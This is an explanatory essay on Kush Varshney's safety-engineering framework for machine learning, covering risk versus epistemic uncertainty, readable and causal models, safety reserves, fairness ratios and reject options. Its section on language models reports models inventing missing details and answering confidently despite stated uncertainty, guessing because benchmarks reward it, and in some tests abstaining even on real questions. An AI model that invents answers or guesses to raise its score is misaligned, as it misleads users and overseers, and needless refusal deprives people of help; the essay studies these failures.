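# Kush Varshney's engineering framework for machine learning safety

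## What did Varshney mean by safety in machine learning?

Machine learning means building a computer model from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In January 2016 Kush Varshney, an electrical engineer at IBM Research, proposed a definition of safety for such models. He borrowed it from safety engineering, the study of how to keep bridges, boilers, trains and chemical plants from hurting people. By this definition, making a system safer means reducing both the risk of harmful outcomes and epistemic uncertainty about them, or ignorance of how likely they are. Varshney argued that standard machine learning deals only with the risk.

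The proposal first appeared in Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), a short paper he presented that February at a workshop on information theory in La Jolla, California. He then wrote a longer version, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), with Homa Alemzadeh, an engineer who had studied accidents in robotic surgery. It went online that October, and Varshney's curriculum vitae (2026) lists its publication in the journal *Big Data* in September 2017. The two papers share the definition and much of the wording, but the second adds case studies.

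Both papers are mainly about supervised learning. Suppose a hospital wants to predict from a patient's records whether the patient has a certain disease. The records are the features and the diagnosis is the label. The hospital has a training set of past patients for whom it knows both. A learning algorithm searches a family of candidate models for one that predicts the labels from the features with few mistakes, as measured by a loss function, which scores how bad each prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one.

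### From outcomes to safety

Varshney's definition of safety starts with outcomes. A system in a given state receives an input and produces an outcome, which people may or may not want. Each outcome has a cost that society can measure, though sometimes with difficulty. One such cost is a numeric level of illness. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Varshney gave a wrong film recommendation as an example of an outcome that probably falls below that threshold.

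Society has to decide where the threshold lies. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. This comparison is less helpful than it seems because it concerns how much harm people will accept rather than what counts as harm, and a death is a harm in either vehicle.

Varshney uses "risk" as decision theorists do, for situations in which the outcome is unknown but the probability of each possible outcome is known. Risk is then the expected cost of harm, calculated by multiplying the cost of each harmful outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a treatment injures one patient in 1,000 and each injury costs $50,000, the risk is $50 per patient.

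Under epistemic uncertainty, some or all of the probabilities are unknown. Someone could in principle gain the missing knowledge, even if gathering it is impractical. This distinguishes it from aleatoric uncertainty, the chance variation that remains even when the probabilities are known. In *Safe Design* (2006), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a bet at the roulette table as an example of a decision under risk, and a choice between two dinner parties as an example of a decision under uncertainty.

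Varshney defines safety as reducing or minimizing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. He also describes it as reducing "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms". When the possible outcomes are not severe enough to count as harms, he and Alemzadeh drop the aim of reducing epistemic uncertainty and consider ordinary risk minimization sufficient.

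The definition has two aims that can conflict. Varshney is willing to give up some measured accuracy to reduce uncertainty, but neither paper contains a method for deciding how much to give up.

### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

The definition is not Varshney's invention, and he credits it to Hansson and another Swedish philosopher, Niklas Möller. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature of safety engineering and sorted them into four categories. Varshney took over all four and looked for a machine learning counterpart to each. In their original, physical setting they look like this:

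- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship full of helium cannot burn as one full of hydrogen can.
- A safety reserve is spare capacity against the unexpected. Engineers who give a bridge a safety factor of 2 design it to bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice.
- Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it fails at its task. The dead man's handle on a train stops the train if the driver falls asleep.
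- Procedural safeguards lie outside the system's core function. A posted warning is one, and so are audits and operator training.

Engineers need the second half of the definition because, if safety meant only low risk, they could stop work once the calculated chance of disaster was small enough. Hansson begins his argument for it with the *Titanic*. The ship's hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People therefore believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank.

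Hansson then imagines a builder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic risk analysis confirms that the chance of its sinking is extremely low. By that estimate, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved, and the money would clearly save more lives elsewhere. Hansson still advises the naval engineer to include lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and the result could be a disaster.

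He finds the same reasoning behind safety factors. Engineers use them partly to guard against heavier loads and weaker materials than foreseen, which they can often describe with probabilities. But they also use them to guard against imperfect theories of how things break, undiscovered failure mechanisms, and their own mistakes. Even for loads and materials, engineers have too little data on the extremes, which matter most. For example, test results often can't show whether a gamma or a lognormal probability distribution describes a material's strength. The choice makes little difference in the middle of the range, but the two distributions can differ greatly in the tails, where the unusually weak specimens are.

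Hansson concedes that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, a goal about knowledge. Learning that a bridge is weak does not strengthen it. He still includes the goal, arguing that better knowledge leads to better decisions about risk, and that someone who picks the less uncertain of two designs keeps the risk within narrower bounds.

A Bayesian would object to the distinction. In Bayesian decision theory, a probability is a degree of belief, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes the ideal as having a definite probability for every statement about the world. An engineer who does not know how often a valve fails can weight each possible failure rate by its plausibility and arrive at a single probability of failure. On this view, that probability already accounts for epistemic uncertainty, so minimizing risk is enough and no second aim is needed.

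Varshney does not really answer this. In 2016 he acknowledged in one sentence that some decision theorists hold the view, and said he was following Möller in keeping the distinction. At the Carnegie Council he granted that "a Bayesian sort of person" might see no difference between risk and uncertainty, and asked the audience to treat them as separate for the talk. The slides for his *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming* (2022) repeat the 2016 sentence almost word for word.

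Hansson argues that probabilities are known for certain only in idealized textbook cases, such as dice, coins and roulette wheels. An analyst who treats any other decision as one under risk has chosen to simplify it. He also doubts that a calculation can account for the possibility that it is wrong.

A Bayesian can try to include the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at one in a billion. The naval engineer believes there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is badly mistaken, and that a ship with a badly mistaken analysis has one chance in 100 of sinking. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure, so the Bayesian may well buy lifeboats too. But almost all of that one in 100,000 comes from two guesses with no data behind them. Hansson's remaining point is that some numbers in a safety calculation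 rest on evidence and others do not, and an engineer who combines them into one figure loses track of which is which.

### What average loss leaves out

Machine learning researchers, on Varshney's account, are in much the same position as the ship-builder's analyst. They have an excellent theory of risk. Write $x$ for the features, $y$ for the label, $p(x,y)$ for the probability density that says how common each combination of the two is, $h$ for a model and $L$ for the loss function. The risk of the model is its expected loss:

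$$R(h) = \iint p(x,y)\, L(h(x),y)\, dx\, dy$$

$R(h)$ is the average loss over all possible cases, weighted by how common each case is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, $R(h)$ is the error rate.

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows $p(x,y)$. What the hospital has is $m$ past patients, and the theory assumes that they are independent random draws from that distribution. So the learning algorithm minimizes the average loss on those patients instead:

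$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1),y_1) + \cdots + L(h(x_m),y_m)}{m}$$

This is empirical risk minimization, which Varshney calls the foundational principle of modern statistical machine learning. It rests on a theorem that, as $m$ grows, the empirical risk approaches the true risk for all the candidate models at once, as long as the family of candidates is not too complex. With a large sample, a model that does well on the examples will therefore also do well in general. When $m$ is small, a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its examples. The standard remedy, structural risk minimization, restricts or penalizes the candidates' complexity.

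"Risk" means something different in machine learning than in decision theory, where it requires known probabilities and counts only harms. $R(h)$ averages over all errors, including trivial ones, under an unknown distribution. By the stricter decision-theoretic definition, then, the developer of a machine learning system always decides under uncertainty, but treats the problem as one of risk by assuming that the examples are plentiful and representative. Varshney lists four gaps in this approach.

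The most serious problem is that the training data may come from the wrong distribution. Our hospital might sell its model to a second hospital that has older patients or uses a different make of scanner. If statisticians know how the two populations differ, they can compensate, for example by giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. Varshney worries about cases where they cannot find out what distribution the examples came from, and so cannot make this kind of correction.

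Even training data drawn from the right distribution can contain almost no examples from large regions of it. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a rare combination of age, illness and medication, and nobody in the training set shares it. The model will still produce a diagnosis, but it will depend entirely on the model's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into the family of candidate models, such as that the chance of disease rises in a straight line with age. If the model is wrong about every such patient, its average error rate goes up by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

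A different kind of gap lies in the loss function. The usual sort looks only at the prediction and the true label, so two mistakes of the same type cost the same whoever suffers them. Varshney's example in the Carnegie talk was a spam filter that discards an important email from one's boss. The standard loss for that is the same as for losing an email that hardly matters. To tell the two apart, the loss has to depend on the features as well, which means replacing $L(h(x),y)$ with $L(x,h(x),y)$. (The example shows only that costs are uneven. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not consider spam filtering a safety issue.)

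A loss function also depends on whose judgment of the outcomes it reflects. A loan applicant wants approval regardless of their apparent ability to repay. The lender wants to approve only those who are likely to repay, and society wants a system that does not discriminate against protected groups. The usual loss function matches only the lender's view. Varshney would like developers to elicit society's values and encode them in the loss function, which he calls nontrivial and dependent on context. Better knowledge of the probabilities would not help here, because developers lack a measure of how bad each outcome is.

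The remaining gap concerns how often people use the model. The theorem about large samples deals with training, but a trained model is also used on a finite number of cases, and its users experience the average over those cases. Suppose a diagnostic model has a true error rate of 1%, its errors are independent of one another, and a clinic uses it on 20 patients. The chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. One error among 20 patients is a rate of 5%, so nearly one such clinic in five will see an error rate at least five times the true one. Over 10 million predictions, the expected number of errors is 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 315, so the observed rate will almost certainly lie between 0.99% and 1.01%.

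Varshney classes this as epistemic uncertainty, but by his own definitions it is aleatoric, meaning chance variation under known probabilities. The example fixes every probability in advance, and the 18% follows from them by arithmetic, without further research into the model or the patients. Ignorance can also play a part if nobody knows what sort of patients will come to the clinic, but the problem is then, again, a possible mismatch between the training data and the cases in use.

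The clinic's patients are no worse off either. Each of the 20 faces the same 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis as each of the 10 million, and most clinics will see no error at all. The difference is in the spread of the results. Someone who has to answer for the worst result in a small group may have good reason to care about spread, and this is a reason not to judge a model by its average alone. But the spread has little to do with missing knowledge, and collecting more knowledge would not fix it.

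Varshney's 2022 slides list only the wrong distribution and the sparse regions under epistemic uncertainty. They omit the small number of cases in use, without explanation. Other researchers also have trouble with the categories of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds incoherence in how machine learning researchers discuss them. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, goes further and argues that popular definitions of the two directly contradict each other.

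Varshney returned to the definition in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which he self-published in 2022. The third chapter, titled *Safety* in Manning's edition, builds on harm, "aleatoric uncertainty and risk", and epistemic uncertainty, and defines safety as minimizing both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In 2016, aleatoric uncertainty had come up only as a contrast to the epistemic kind. The book gives them equal standing, with one section pairing aleatoric uncertainty with probability and the next pairing epistemic uncertainty with possibility. The clinic with 20 patients fits this version because chance variation is now one of the two things to minimize.

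But risk and aleatoric uncertainty are different quantities. A machine that is certain to injure every patient involves neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty, so under the new wording, taken literally, it would be safe. The 2016 wording avoids this problem because the expected harm from such a machine is as high as it can be.

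## Can model design and safety margins guard against unfamiliar data?

Two of Varshney's four strategies deal mainly with cases a model meets in use that differ from its training data. Inherently safe design excludes anything from the model that might fail on new data. Safety reserves limit how badly the model can perform in the worst case its developer has considered.

### Models that people can read

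Training data often contain quirks, patterns that hold in the sample but will not hold when the model is used. Deep neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, can use these quirks to score well. Such models are so complicated that nobody can easily tell which patterns they depend on. Varshney treats the quirks as the hazard and suggests two ways to remove it. One is to require models that people can read, so that they can notice quirks and take them out. The other is to use only features that cause the outcome.

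Varshney and Alemzadeh give an example of the first from IBM. The company wanted to predict from personnel and pay records which employees would resign in the next six months. The team insisted on a readable model and used C5.0, which builds decision trees and can present them as if-then rules. The rules showed that a few of the predictive features came from the contracts of people who had joined IBM when it bought their company, which committed them to stay for a fixed period. The pattern was real in the records, but it would not continue. Testing the model on other records from the same years would probably have missed the problem, because they contained the same pattern.

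However, the rules did not show that the pattern was temporary; a reader had to know about the acquisition and what it meant. Readability makes a model's quirks easier to find, but a model with a quirk stays hazardous until a well-informed reader finds the quirk. A helium-filled airship, by contrast, cannot burn even if nobody inspects it. Varshney and Alemzadeh also give no figures for how a black box, a model too complicated to read, would have done on the same problem. As of 2017, they knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design of this kind.

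A developer might prefer to keep a complicated model and explain its predictions afterwards. Varshney and Alemzadeh wrote in the October 2016 IBM version of their paper that this does not count as inherently safe design, and they added in the 2017 version that the explanation is not the rule the model actually uses. A simplified explanation can agree with the model on nearly every past case and still omit a quirk that affects its next prediction.

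In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. She describes applications in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where readable models could replace them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) is more optimistic about readable models than Varshney, who accepts that they may be less accurate. It says it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and advises developers to aim for a readable model that is just as accurate. It adds that most developers do not try to do this.

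One of its examples is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. But secrecy is a separate problem from complexity, because the public could not have checked even a three-line formula if the company had kept it secret.

### Only the causes

The argument for using causal features is that a cause should keep having its effect when the surroundings change, while a mere correlation may not hold. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some domains, such as certain groups of people, and tested them on another.

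The researchers sorted each task's features by what is known about cause and effect. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced the feature. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those that plausibly influenced the outcome and those where the influence could run both ways. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking counted as causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. High blood pressure was in neither set because it is an effect of diabetes.

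Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models across 16 tasks. In every task, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old domain and the new one, within the margin of error. Models that used only causal features lost significantly more accuracy in the new domain than the all-feature models in seven tasks. They lost less in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, where their accuracy was stable but useless because they predicted the more common outcome for practically everyone.

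In two of the hospital tasks, the strict causal sets contained only 5 of 7,491 features, so part of the shortfall Nastl and Hardt measured may come from discarding information. The wider sets are a fairer test, and they did better. Their loss of accuracy in the new domain was indistinguishable from that of the full models in 15 of 16 tasks. In this milder result, leaving out the non-causal features brought no gain. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes, which Varshney's rule forbids, improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks where the data included such effects.

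In theory, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome has the lowest possible worst-case error when the features can shift arbitrarily far, provided that the data include every cause and the link from causes to outcome stays fixed. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute this, but they doubt that ordinary tables of data meet those conditions, which may explain why such models did so badly.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden factors that influence both the features and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. When the policy differs between states, the apparent link between income and food stamps differs too, even though income is a cause. Other features can then improve predictions because they carry information about the hidden factor. On benchmark data, their gradient boosting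 models averaged 69.9% accuracy in new domains with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. An ordinary neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%).

The size of the shift matters too. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy model of skin cancer that has two causes and two symptoms. The quantity to predict, which we can think of as the severity of the disease, is the sum of the causes plus random noise. Each symptom is the severity plus its own noise, and every noise term has a variance of 1.

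A model that uses only the causes cannot predict the noise in the severity, so its average squared error is 1. The symptoms carry information about that noise, and a model with all four features gets the error down to 1/3. Now suppose that in a new population one symptom reads higher by an amount $t$ at the same severity. The full model gives each symptom a weight of 1/3, so its predictions are off by $t/3$ on average, and its error becomes

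$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{t^2}{9}$$

The causes-only model still has an error of 1. It is better than the full model only if $t$ is more than about 2.4, a large shift when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A third option is to keep the causes and the symptom that did not shift. That model has an error of 1/2 whatever $t$ is, and it is better than the full model once $t$ passes about 1.2.

Varshney's rule is therefore too strict here, because it excludes a symptom that is both informative and safe. A developer needs features whose joint relationship to the outcome stays the same. Some of these features are not causes, and if Reddy and colleagues are right, some causes do not qualify. Training data alone cannot show which relationships will hold in a new population, so Kostin and colleagues use a few labeled cases from that population to choose among candidate models. In the toy example,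 four such cases were too few to sort the candidates reliably at medium shifts, while using eight was markedly more reliable.

Two other papers from 2026 report gains from using causal ideas as a guide instead of a filter. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features using an approximate causal map. Under artificial shifts, it lost a quarter to a third as much performance as the strongest correlation-based methods. Those shifts left the causal mechanisms intact by design, which is the condition under which the theory favors causes. But the system also kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance under real shifts of place and time, such as from California to Texas. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) reports better predictions on shifted data than its competitors. Its method looks for features that give a low error on average and a similar error everywhere,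 so it selects for stability more than for causes.

The choice of benchmark also affects whether causal methods appear to help. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) finds that datasets can reveal an advantage of causal methods when misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. A developer who has reason to expect such a reversal, as IBM did with the contracts, should drop the feature involved. When a developer has no such reason, the evidence gives little support for dropping every feature that is not a cause.

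### Reserves against the worst case

Safety reserves leave the choice of features alone and change what the learning algorithm tries to minimize. Write $\theta$ for whatever the developer does not know, such as which population the patients will come from. $R(h,\theta)$ is the risk of model $h$ in scenario $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest risk that any candidate model could reach if the developer knew $\theta$. Varshney suggests choosing the model that minimizes, or at least limits, one of these:

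$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

In Varshney's framework, the ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference corresponds to a safety margin. The developer can use either without specifying how likely each scenario is, which makes both suitable for epistemic uncertainty.

The two can give opposite advice. Take two scenarios and two models, with error rates as the measure of risk:

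| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 0.01 | 0.10 | | |
| Model P | 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Model Q | 0.04 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.03 |

P is the safer model by the ratio, but Q is safer by the difference. Among 1,000 patients, P can make 150 more errors than necessary, while Q can make at most 30 more. If every error does about the same harm, the difference is the better guide because it reflects the number of patients affected. The ratio gives great weight to scenarios in which near-perfect prediction is possible, and it is undefined if the best achievable risk is zero. Varshney and Alemzadeh offer both formulas without saying when to use each.

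Neither formula limits the harm itself. If the best achievable error rate in some scenario is 40%, a model that reaches it has a ratio of 1 and a difference of 0, even though it is wrong about two patients in five. The formulas compare a model with other models, whereas a bridge engineer compares the bridge's strength with its load. A developer would therefore also need to set a level of risk above which nobody uses the model.

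The maximum also covers only the scenarios on the developer's list, and the formula doesn't determine which scenarios belong there. In the skin cancer example, the best achievable error is always 1/3. If the largest shift on the list is $T$, the worst difference is $T^2/9$ for the full model and 1/6 for the model with the causes and the stable symptom. A developer will therefore choose the full model if the list includes shifts of up to 1, but the other model if it includes shifts of up to 2.

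Real robust training methods have the same weakness. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), one of the best known, sorts the training data into groups and tries to lower the loss of whichever group has the highest, without comparing that loss to the best achievable risk. Kostin and colleagues consider training data from two populations that differ only in one cause of skin cancer. Group DRO then produces the same model as ordinary training and gives no extra protection against a shift in the symptom, because the training groups contained no such shift.

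Reddy and colleagues compared Group DRO with ordinary training on their benchmark data. In new domains, Group DRO averaged 72.3% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary neural network and 77.0% for gradient boosting. On data like the training data, it was further behind, with 78.4% against 83.6% for the ordinary network and 85.2% for gradient boosting. Group DRO also trailed the ordinary network, 79.6% to 80.9%, in another comparison in the slides for *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference talk by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues.

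These scores are averages, though, and a safety reserve is expected to lower the average, so the score for the worst-performing group is a better test. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports both scores for TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Without adaptation, TabPFN's average score over three datasets was 79.6, and its worst-group score was 66.8. One version of the paper's robust adaptation method scored 79.2 and 71.1, and a second scored 79.9 and 77.2. The second version raised the worst-group score by more than ten points without lowering the average.

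The gains were uneven. On one of the three datasets, the first version lowered both the average score and the worst score, which fell from 77.0 to 70.9. The second version raised the worst score on that dataset to 79.3 but lowered the average by about a point and a half. Robust training can protect groups that the developer has thought of, but the developer has to check whether it has worked.

### Fairness as a safety factor

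Varshney also uses the idea of a reserve to keep a model from doing much more harm to one group than to another. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of a project in India where a model would help decide which of the rural poor to approve for solar panel loans. The application forms included surnames, which in that part of India are a strong sign of religion and caste. Using surnames raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the system less fair. In the 2016 version, they said only that using the surname might have been hazardous.

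Leaving the surname out does not solve the problem, because other features may be correlated with it. They recommend a safety margin on the model's accuracy for the different groups, but give no figures for how much fairer this made the loans.

Their general formula is a ratio. On top is the harm to the protected group, and underneath is the harm to everyone else:

$$\frac{\iint_{\text{protected}} L(x,h(x),y)\,p(x,y)\,dx\,dy}{\iint_{\text{others}} L(x,h(x),y)\,p(x,y)\,dx\,dy}$$

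In his first paper, Varshney requires this ratio to be at least some minimum, such as 4/5. The number comes from the four-fifths rule for disparate impact, under which a protected group should receive a benefit, such as being hired, at no less than four-fifths of the rate of others. A minimum makes sense for a benefit but is backwards for a harm, because it doesn't limit how much worse off the protected group can be. The October 2016 version repeats the mistake, and the 2017 version corrects it to a maximum of 5/4.

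A second problem remains in all three versions: the integrals, as printed, add up the harm over each group without dividing by the group's size. Suppose the protected group is 10% of the population and the model harms 30% of its members, but only 10% of everyone else. The totals are 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Their ratio is 1/3, which is below 5/4, so the model passes even though it harms members of the protected group at three times the rate of everyone else. The 2016 rule is worse because the model fails it, but a developer could make it pass by raising the rate of harm in the protected group to 72%.

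Dividing each total by the group's share of the population corrects this by giving the average harm per person. The ratio in the example is then 3, and the model fails, as it should. In his Carnegie Council talk, *When it comes to machine learning*, Varshney described the aim as keeping a ratio of "conditional probabilities or conditional risks" close. A conditional risk is this average within a group, so the error is probably in the notation rather than the idea.

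Even the corrected ratio is an odd safety factor because it contains no spare capacity. A cap of 5/4 permits up to 25% more harm to the protected group, and it doesn't protect against surprises unless the developer also applies it to data that differ from the training data.

The result also depends on which outcome counts as the harm. Suppose the solar lender approves 5% of applicants from a protected caste and 10% of all others. The ratio of approval rates is 1/2, which violates the four-fifths rule. But the refusal rates are 95% and 90%, and their ratio of about 1.06 is well below the cap of 5/4.

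## How are people and procedures meant to catch a model's failures?

Some models will fail in use, however carefully developers choose features and reserves. Varshney's other two strategies, safe fail and procedural safeguards, address these failures. In machine learning, safe fail usually means handing the case to a person. Procedural safeguards include simulated tests and published code and data.

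### Declining to predict

The main safe-fail technique in machine learning is the reject option, in which the model flags a case it cannot predict reliably and a person examines it instead. Developers usually have the model do this when a case falls close to the decision boundary, the line where the model switches from one answer to the other.

Take a model with a single feature $x$, say the level of some substance in the blood, that gives the probability of a disease as

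$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-5)}}$$

The boundary is at $x = 5$, where the probability is 1/2. If the hospital refers every patient with a probability between 10% and 90% to a doctor, the doctor will see those with levels between about 2.8 and 7.2. This is sensible if the training patients had levels from 0 to 10. Sick and healthy patients overlap in the middle of that range, so any rule will misclassify some of them.

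A patient then arrives with a level of 40. The formula puts the chance that this patient is healthy at less than one in a quadrillion, although the training set contained nobody remotely similar. The near-certainty comes from the shape of the curve, which the developer chose. The data are just as compatible with a disease that becomes rarer above a level of 20. Because the usual trigger for human review is low confidence, this patient would be the last one referred to the doctor.

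Varshney therefore advises against using the trigger in regions without training examples, and would always send cases with rare combinations of features to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe one such case at IBM, an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else in the data.

Neither paper explains how to recognize a rare combination of features. It is easy to see that a single feature's value of 40 is outside a range of 0 to 10. But 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion possible combinations, so nearly every patient may be unique, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

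Review also takes time. If a hospital refers 100 patients a day to doctors and each review takes ten minutes, the doctors need nearly 17 hours in total. If the model would have been wrong about 30 of those patients and the doctors are wrong about 20, review reduces the number of errors by ten. Doctors have seldom seen rare cases either, so they may do no better than the model on them unless they can do something it cannot, such as order another test.

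The 2017 paper adds that when a system works on a scale of milliseconds, which leaves no time for review, the only option is something like a dead man's switch, which stops the system "in a reasonable manner".

### When a language model should say "I don't know"

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can say that it won't answer a question, which researchers call abstention. They call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations partly to sparse data. For example, a model can't infer a stranger's birthday from any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model fresh from its initial training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

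Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect

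$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs three points, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs nine. The penalty works like a reject option with the cost of an error built in. It still depends on the model's estimate of $p$, so it would not have helped the patient with a level of 40.

Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the same research, reports their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

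*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a successor paper published in *Nature* in April 2026, tested a simple external trigger on four leading models. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, but the reported scores imply that it cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. The trigger cannot catch a mistake that the model makes in both answers.

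The researchers also told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. When abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, all four models, when run without the agreement check, would have scored higher by always abstaining.

A model may need to decline a question because it lacks a necessary detail, not only because it concerns an obscure fact. For example, someone may ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including ones with missing details, false premises and no known answer. They tested 20 models and used another language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of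 the time.

The models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, and almost never on a set of medical questions. Making a model larger hardly helped. Meta's Llama models abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse, by 24% on average in two models that the researchers compared with their original versions. Abstention worsened even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed essential information. The models often expressed uncertainty while reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models fail to abstain even though their internal states indicate that a problem has no solution.

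After Kirichenko and colleagues added a general instruction describing when a model should not answer, abstention rose without many more needless refusals. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness.

Those models are now old, and newer ones are much better at factual recall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, scores models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, on a scale from -100 to 100. On the benchmark's original version, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score is now 54, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

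That model is Gemini 4 Carbon. Judging by its published scores, it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gives no full answer to the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but judging by its score of 46, it gets about 22% wrong. Fable is the better choice if errors do little harm, and Carbon if they do serious harm. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it doesn't measure how many the model got right.

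Other tests from 2026 are less encouraging, though they include few of the newest models. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) took multiple-choice clinical questions, removed the right answer and added "insufficient information" as an option. The most cautious model, GPT-4o, abstained in 38% of cases, while GPT-5 picked a wrong answer in 81%. This test is closer to Varshney's concern than a quiz is, because a doctor's question often lacks important information.

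*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on invented concepts. The models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what a concept meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a high abstention rate can reflect a general reluctance to answer.

A hospital that waits for a model to refuse could also miss cases where the model's confidence is low. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini 3 series almost never refused, and stated low confidence instead. With these models, the surrounding software has to read the stated confidence and pass the case on when it is low.

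### Surgical robots

Varshney and Alemzadeh use two physical systems as examples, and surgical robots offer the better record of what happens when people take over. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used language-processing software to search reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions, in a period with about 1.75 million robotic operations in the US. A surgeon steers such a robot from a console, so the figures are evidence about safe fail in general, not about learned models.

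In 7.3% of the events, the surgical team switched to a non-robotic technique. Teams restarted the system in 3.1% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. They switched in 62% of the 536 system errors, in which the robot's safety mechanisms had detected a fault that it could not correct by itself. They switched in only 9% of the 1,078 cases in which instruments moved or turned on or off unexpectedly, or failed to work. Those cases included 52 injuries and two deaths.

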